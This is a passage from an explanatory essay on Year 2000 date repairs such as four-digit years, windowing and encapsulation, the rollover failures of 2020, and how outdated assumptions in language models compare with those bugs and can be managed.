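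The act protected written statements that a company labelled as Year 2000 readiness disclosures. If a manufacturer disclosed that one of its controllers had failed a test, a customer who sued generally couldn't use the disclosure to prove the fault. Someone who sued over a false statement needed clear and convincing evidence that the company knew it was false, meant to deceive, or was reckless about its accuracy. Competitors could also work together on repairs until July 2001 without breaking antitrust law, as long as they didn't fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts.

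The protection didn't stop regulators from acting against a company, and customers kept almost all their rights under existing contracts. A supplier that had promised working software was therefore still bound by that promise, even if it disclosed that the software would fail.

The Senate committee named shared information as one reason for the smooth transition, but didn't measure how much of that sharing the law caused. Figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under United Nations auspices, give a rough idea of how much money shared knowledge and better tools could save. Repairs to business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and the price later fell to a few cents. At 3 cents a line, repairing a 300,000-line program would cost $9,000 instead of at least $300,000.

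### Four-digit years and windowing

The most thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. This removed the ambiguity, but programmers had to change every file and screen that held a date, and every program that exchanged dates with another program. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, a 1998 article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, advised organisations with large applications not to start this conversion so late unless they had no alternative.

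Windowing was quicker because the stored data stayed the same. Programmers added a rule that used a dividing year d to work out the century of a two-digit year yy:

- if yy < d, the year is 2000 + yy
- if yy ≥ d, the year is 1900 + yy

With a dividing year of 20, the rule turns 13 into 2013 and 68 into 1968. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) gives the same examples. In 2000, the program correctly calculates the age of a woman born in 1964 as 2000 − 1964 = 36. In 2020, it reads the current year as 1920 and calculates her age as 1920 − 1964 = −44.

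The window always covers 100 years, in this case 1920 to 2019. A larger d postpones the failure but excludes more past years. With a dividing year of 60, the program works until the end of 2059 but reads a birth year of 1955 as 2055. Two repaired systems can also disagree. If one divides at 20 and another at 30, the first reads the year 25 as 1925 and the second reads it as 2025.

Some programmers used a sliding window, which moves forward with the current date. Suppose it always covers the past 80 years and the next 19. In 2000 it runs from 1920 to 2019, so the program correctly reads a pensioner's birth year of 25 as 1925. In 2006 it runs from 1926 to 2025, so the program reads the same birth year as 2025. The program can handle new dates indefinitely, but it begins to misread old ones. IBM warned users of its COBOL programming language that they would eventually have to change all their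 date programs and databases anyway.

Another repair, called encapsulation, shifted dates back by 28 years, because dates fall on the same days of the week after that interval. The program treated 2000 as 1972, and extra code corrected the year on screens and in reports. Any such program that still uses two-digit years will reach its limit at the start of 2028, which it treats as 2000.

### The failures of 2020

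Many programmers had chosen 20 as the dividing year, probably expecting the software to be replaced before 2020, but some of it was still running then. Aite-Novarica's *Considering the Y2K Problem—Again* describes a large insurer whose first bills of 2020 carried the year 1920. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* quotes a programmer who reported that a "non-trivial number" of systems had the same fault.

The best-known failure of that week, in New York's parking meters, probably had a different cause. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Parking meters fail across New York City due to 2020 software issue* reported that the meters stopped accepting cards, and that the city blamed an end date of 1 January 2020 that the vendor had set in the payment software and never updated. Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, doubted that this was a windowing fault. The end date resembles the expiry date of a security certificate.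 Crews had to reconfigure the city's 14,000 meters one at a time, as Engadget's *Y2K-type glitch is causing NYC parking meters to reject credit cards* (2020) reported.

A repair can have its own expiry date, as happened with Splunk, a program that companies use to search their computer records. Its date-reading rule accepted two-digit years only if they began with 9, 0 or 1, so it failed for 2020. There is no evidence that this rule was a Year 2000 repair. The fix for customers in Splunk's notice *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* was to add 2 to the accepted first digits, which postponed the failure to 2030. A second correction, for dates stored as a count of seconds, raised the highest accepted value from 1,599,999,999 to 1,699,999,999. The count passed that value on 14 November 2023, less than four years after the notice.

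Other windows end later. Cram (2025), in *SET-DATE-WINDOW to adjust the pivot point for a 2-digit year*, reminded users of the D3 database that its dividing year is 30 by default, so it reads the two-digit year 31 as 1931. A one-line command moves the dividing year to 60. But the database gives correct dates until dates in 2031 come up, so users who don't know about the limit have little reason to look for it.

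### Was the effort excessive?

Critics argued that it might have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed. They pointed to countries such as Italy and Russia, which had spent far less per person than the United States and had few serious problems. American small businesses seemed to support the argument. An estimated 1.5 million of them had made no repairs, yet the Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems on the first working day of 2000, roughly the usual number.

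The Cooperation Center replied that the countries weren't comparable, because those with fewer computers had less to fix and late starters benefited from cheaper tools and other people's tests. But even after the center adjusted for the number of automated systems, its spending index ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Falling repair prices could explain much of that gap, though probably not all of it.

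The Senate committee added that many organisations abroad had set their clocks back, which hid the fault without repairing it. It also suspected that many failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries listed no incidents on an official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Small businesses that did nothing may still have received repairs through routine updates to software they had bought.

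Tests before 2000 found serious faults. In an article reprinted by Gulf Times, Martyn Thomas recalls that 10% of Visa card machines couldn't handle cards that expired after 1999, and that a fault in Britain's Rapier missile system would have stopped it from firing. But experts overestimated how many of the chips built into equipment would fail. In late 1998 they expected 2% to 3%, while tests a year later pointed to 0.001%.

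The committee judged the whole effort justified, although it and the center were partly assessing their own work. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that repairs to essential systems were necessary but some of the other spending probably wasn't. Waiting for failures would have worked for a ticket machine that stopped at midnight, but it would have been a poor plan for the screening program in Sheffield, which kept producing normal-looking results.

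The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs. The comparison is easy to make for a language model, because a company can ask it the same questions with and without web search and count the errors that search prevents.

### Rollover bugs and models compared

The table compares a typical rollover bug with an outdated assumption in a model's weights.

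| | Rollover bug | Outdated assumption in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure date | Programmers can usually calculate it from the code | Usually unknown, except for scheduled changes such as a new law |
| Onset | Sudden, and often the same day for many systems | Sudden for each fact, gradual across thousands of facts |
| Location | Particular lines of code or data fields | Spread across weights that also serve other purposes |
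| Repetition | The same date and input normally give the same fault | The answer can vary with the wording, the date in the prompt or chance |
| Warning | Sometimes a crash, sometimes a wrong result | Almost never an error message |
| Who can repair it | Whoever has the source code | Whoever has the weights; others can only add text, searches or checks |
| Checking the repair | Set the date ahead and compare the output with the calculated answer | Compare answers with today's facts, and repeat the check later |

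Some cases cross the columns. Nobody could calculate the end of Japan's Heisei era from a program's code, for example.

Models have no fixed deadline for repairs, and this matters most for planning. Everyone working on the Year 2000 problem knew when they had to finish, which helped managers get money and staff. A model's share of outdated answers can grow a little every month without anyone ever having to make a decision.

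### Which steps work for models

A company can inventory everything around a model, listing the models it uses with their cutoffs, along with its prompts, memories and price tables, and naming an owner for each, but it can't list what the weights contain. The nearest substitute is to write down the facts that would change the result of each task, though this will miss assumptions that nobody thinks of. For the purchasing agent, the list would include the price ceiling, the approver and the tax rule.

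Ranking by consequence transfers well, but an estimated rate of change has to replace most failure dates. A rough measure is

expected yearly cost = changes per year × days until someone notices × cost per day.

Suppose the agent's access key expires once a year, and staff notice within a day, at a cost of $500. The approver changes every four years on average, but the resulting error goes unnoticed for 60 days and costs $100 a day. The expected annual cost is $500 for the key and 0.25 × 60 × $100 = $1,500 for the approver, so the approver should come first, even though the key fails more often and on a known date.

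Most repairs to models resemble windowing, because they only postpone the expiry date. A new model has a later cutoff, and a note in the prompt is correct until the fact changes again. Anthropic's note to Claude Opus 4.6 that Donald Trump is president will be false by 20 January 2029 at the latest. The closest equivalent of expanding years to four digits is a table that lists values with the dates for which they are valid. Whoever makes a temporary repair should record when it expires and who will renew it. Such records might have prevented many of the failures of 2020.

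The Year 2000 approach to testing applies only partly to models. A Year 2000 team could finish most of its work before the deadline, but a model has to be tested for as long as it is in use, because no test run in 2026 can check its answers against the facts of 2028.

Year 2000 contingency plans can be adapted for models with little change. A company can decide in advance who will approve orders if it has to stop its AI purchasing agent, and what the agent should do if a price source is unavailable. In 1999 organisations knew which night to have extra staff on duty, but a company using a model has to start its plan when errors rise. It can still schedule extra checks around elections and the dates when new laws take effect.

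Disclosure could work better for models than it did in 1998, because thousands of companies use the same few models. If one company finds that a model gives an outdated tax rule, every other company using that model can benefit. Developers already publish a training cutoff for each model and could add test results by subject. Fear of lawsuits might discourage them, as it did companies in 1998, but a temporary law like the one Congress passed then wouldn't suit a problem with no end date.

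### Defect or normal ageing?

Many rollover bugs weren't coding mistakes. Like an outdated model, the programs worked as their developers built them. Two-digit years served their purpose for decades, but the expectation that someone would replace the programs in time proved wrong. A company that still uses a 2025 model for current prices in 2027, without search or a price table, is taking a similar risk.

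The objection is right about the remedy. A programmer who repaired date code in 1998 knew that 2000 follows 1999 and only had to make the program handle it. No one in 2026 can repair a model so that it knows who will win an election in 2028. A model's ignorance of later events is therefore not a defect, but an application is defective if it presents the model's old answers as current, because its builder could have looked up the model's training cutoff and added a check.

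Some failures are defects in the model itself. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave advice on preparing for a health check that its reasoning had placed in the past. Its successor didn't make this error, so a developer can apparently fix such a fault without knowing anything about the future.
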